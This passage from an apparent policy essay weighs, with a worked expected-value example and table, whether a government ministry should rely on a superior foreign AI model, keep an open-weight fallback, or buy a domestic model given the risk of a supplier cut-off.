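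Europe would still depend on American companies if they owned its new data centres, and even European-owned data centres would need Nvidia's chips. Lagarde cited an estimate that self-sufficient chip supply chains in each major region would cost more than $1 trillion upfront and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 percent. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) therefore recommends that Europe speed up permits, expand its power grids, and strengthen its position within the Western system of controls on AI technology rather than leave it.

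### Capability against the risk of a cut-off

A government can estimate whether a better foreign model is worth the risk of losing access to it. Suppose the foreign model is worth €20 million more a year to a ministry than a domestic one, and a cut-off would cost the ministry €150 million. If the probability of a cut-off in any year is *p*, the foreign model's average annual advantage is 20 − 150*p* million euros, which is positive if *p* is below about 13 percent.

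The ministry could also use the foreign model but keep a fallback ready, such as an open-weight model on its own computers. Suppose the fallback costs €5 million a year and reduces the loss from a cut-off to €30 million. The average advantage over the domestic model is then €(15 − 30*p*) million.

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Foreign model alone | Foreign model with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +18.5 | +14.7 |
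| 5% | +12.5 | +13.5 |
| 10% | +5 | +12 |
| 20% | −10 | +9 |
| 50% | −55 | 0 |

The fallback is worth its price once *p* exceeds about 4 percent, and the combination is better than the domestic model until *p* reaches 50 percent. A ministry with these costs can therefore choose the combination without a precise estimate of the risk, as long as it believes *p* is within that range.

The results depend heavily on how much better the foreign model is. If domestic models improved until the foreign one was worth only €5 million more, the cost of the fallback would cancel that advantage, and the ministry should buy the foreign model alone if *p* was below 3 percent and the domestic model otherwise. If the foreign model was worth €60 million more, it would be the better choice even without a fallback until *p* reached 40 percent.

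The June order is weak evidence about *p* because it cost far less than €150 million. A ministry that spent 18 days using a model worth €20 million a year less would lose about €1 million, plus the trouble of switching. The order therefore shouldn't be counted as one cut-off in the four years since ChatGPT's release, which would put *p* at 25 percent a year. We should instead estimate the chance of a long cut-off from every model the ministry could easily use, and no American ally has had one.

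### What the calculation leaves out

A supplier's government can use the threat of a cut-off without carrying it out. In the example, a ministry without a fallback would be better off making any concession that cost less than €150 million, while a ministry with one would refuse any that cost more than €30 million. The fallback can therefore save more than it costs even if no cut-off happens. It may also make a threat less likely, because the supplier's government would have less to gain from one.

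A fallback model protects the ministry only if it does not fail at the same time as the main one. A second American model would guard against one company's bankruptcy but not an order covering all American developers. A Chinese open-weight model on the ministry's own computers would keep working under such an order, but it might contain hidden behaviour that no test can rule out. A European model would avoid both problems but would be somewhat lower in quality. All of them would probably run on American chips, although chips already installed would keep working for years.

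A cut-off is most likely during a serious dispute or a war, when the ministry needs its systems most, so the loss could be much larger than €150 million. A government may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of disaster, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fires on average. The case for paying more is stronger for a power grid or an army than for a translation office.

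The numbers will change as the country gets used to the foreign model. If nobody buys the domestic model, its developers lose the revenue and experience they need to improve it, and their engineers find other work. The ministry's staff may forget how to do the job without AI. The loss from a cut-off then grows each year, while the domestic alternative gets worse. But using the best foreign model can also build skills, because people learn how to fit AI into their work and can apply much of that knowledge to other models. Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests that a country that refuses the better product to stay independent could lose more skills than it saves.

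A fallback that nobody uses gets worse too, because software changes, passwords expire, and the people who set it up leave. A ministry can prevent this by sending a tenth of its ordinary work through the fallback and switching over completely for one day every few months. Doing so would also show whether €30 million is a realistic estimate of the loss.
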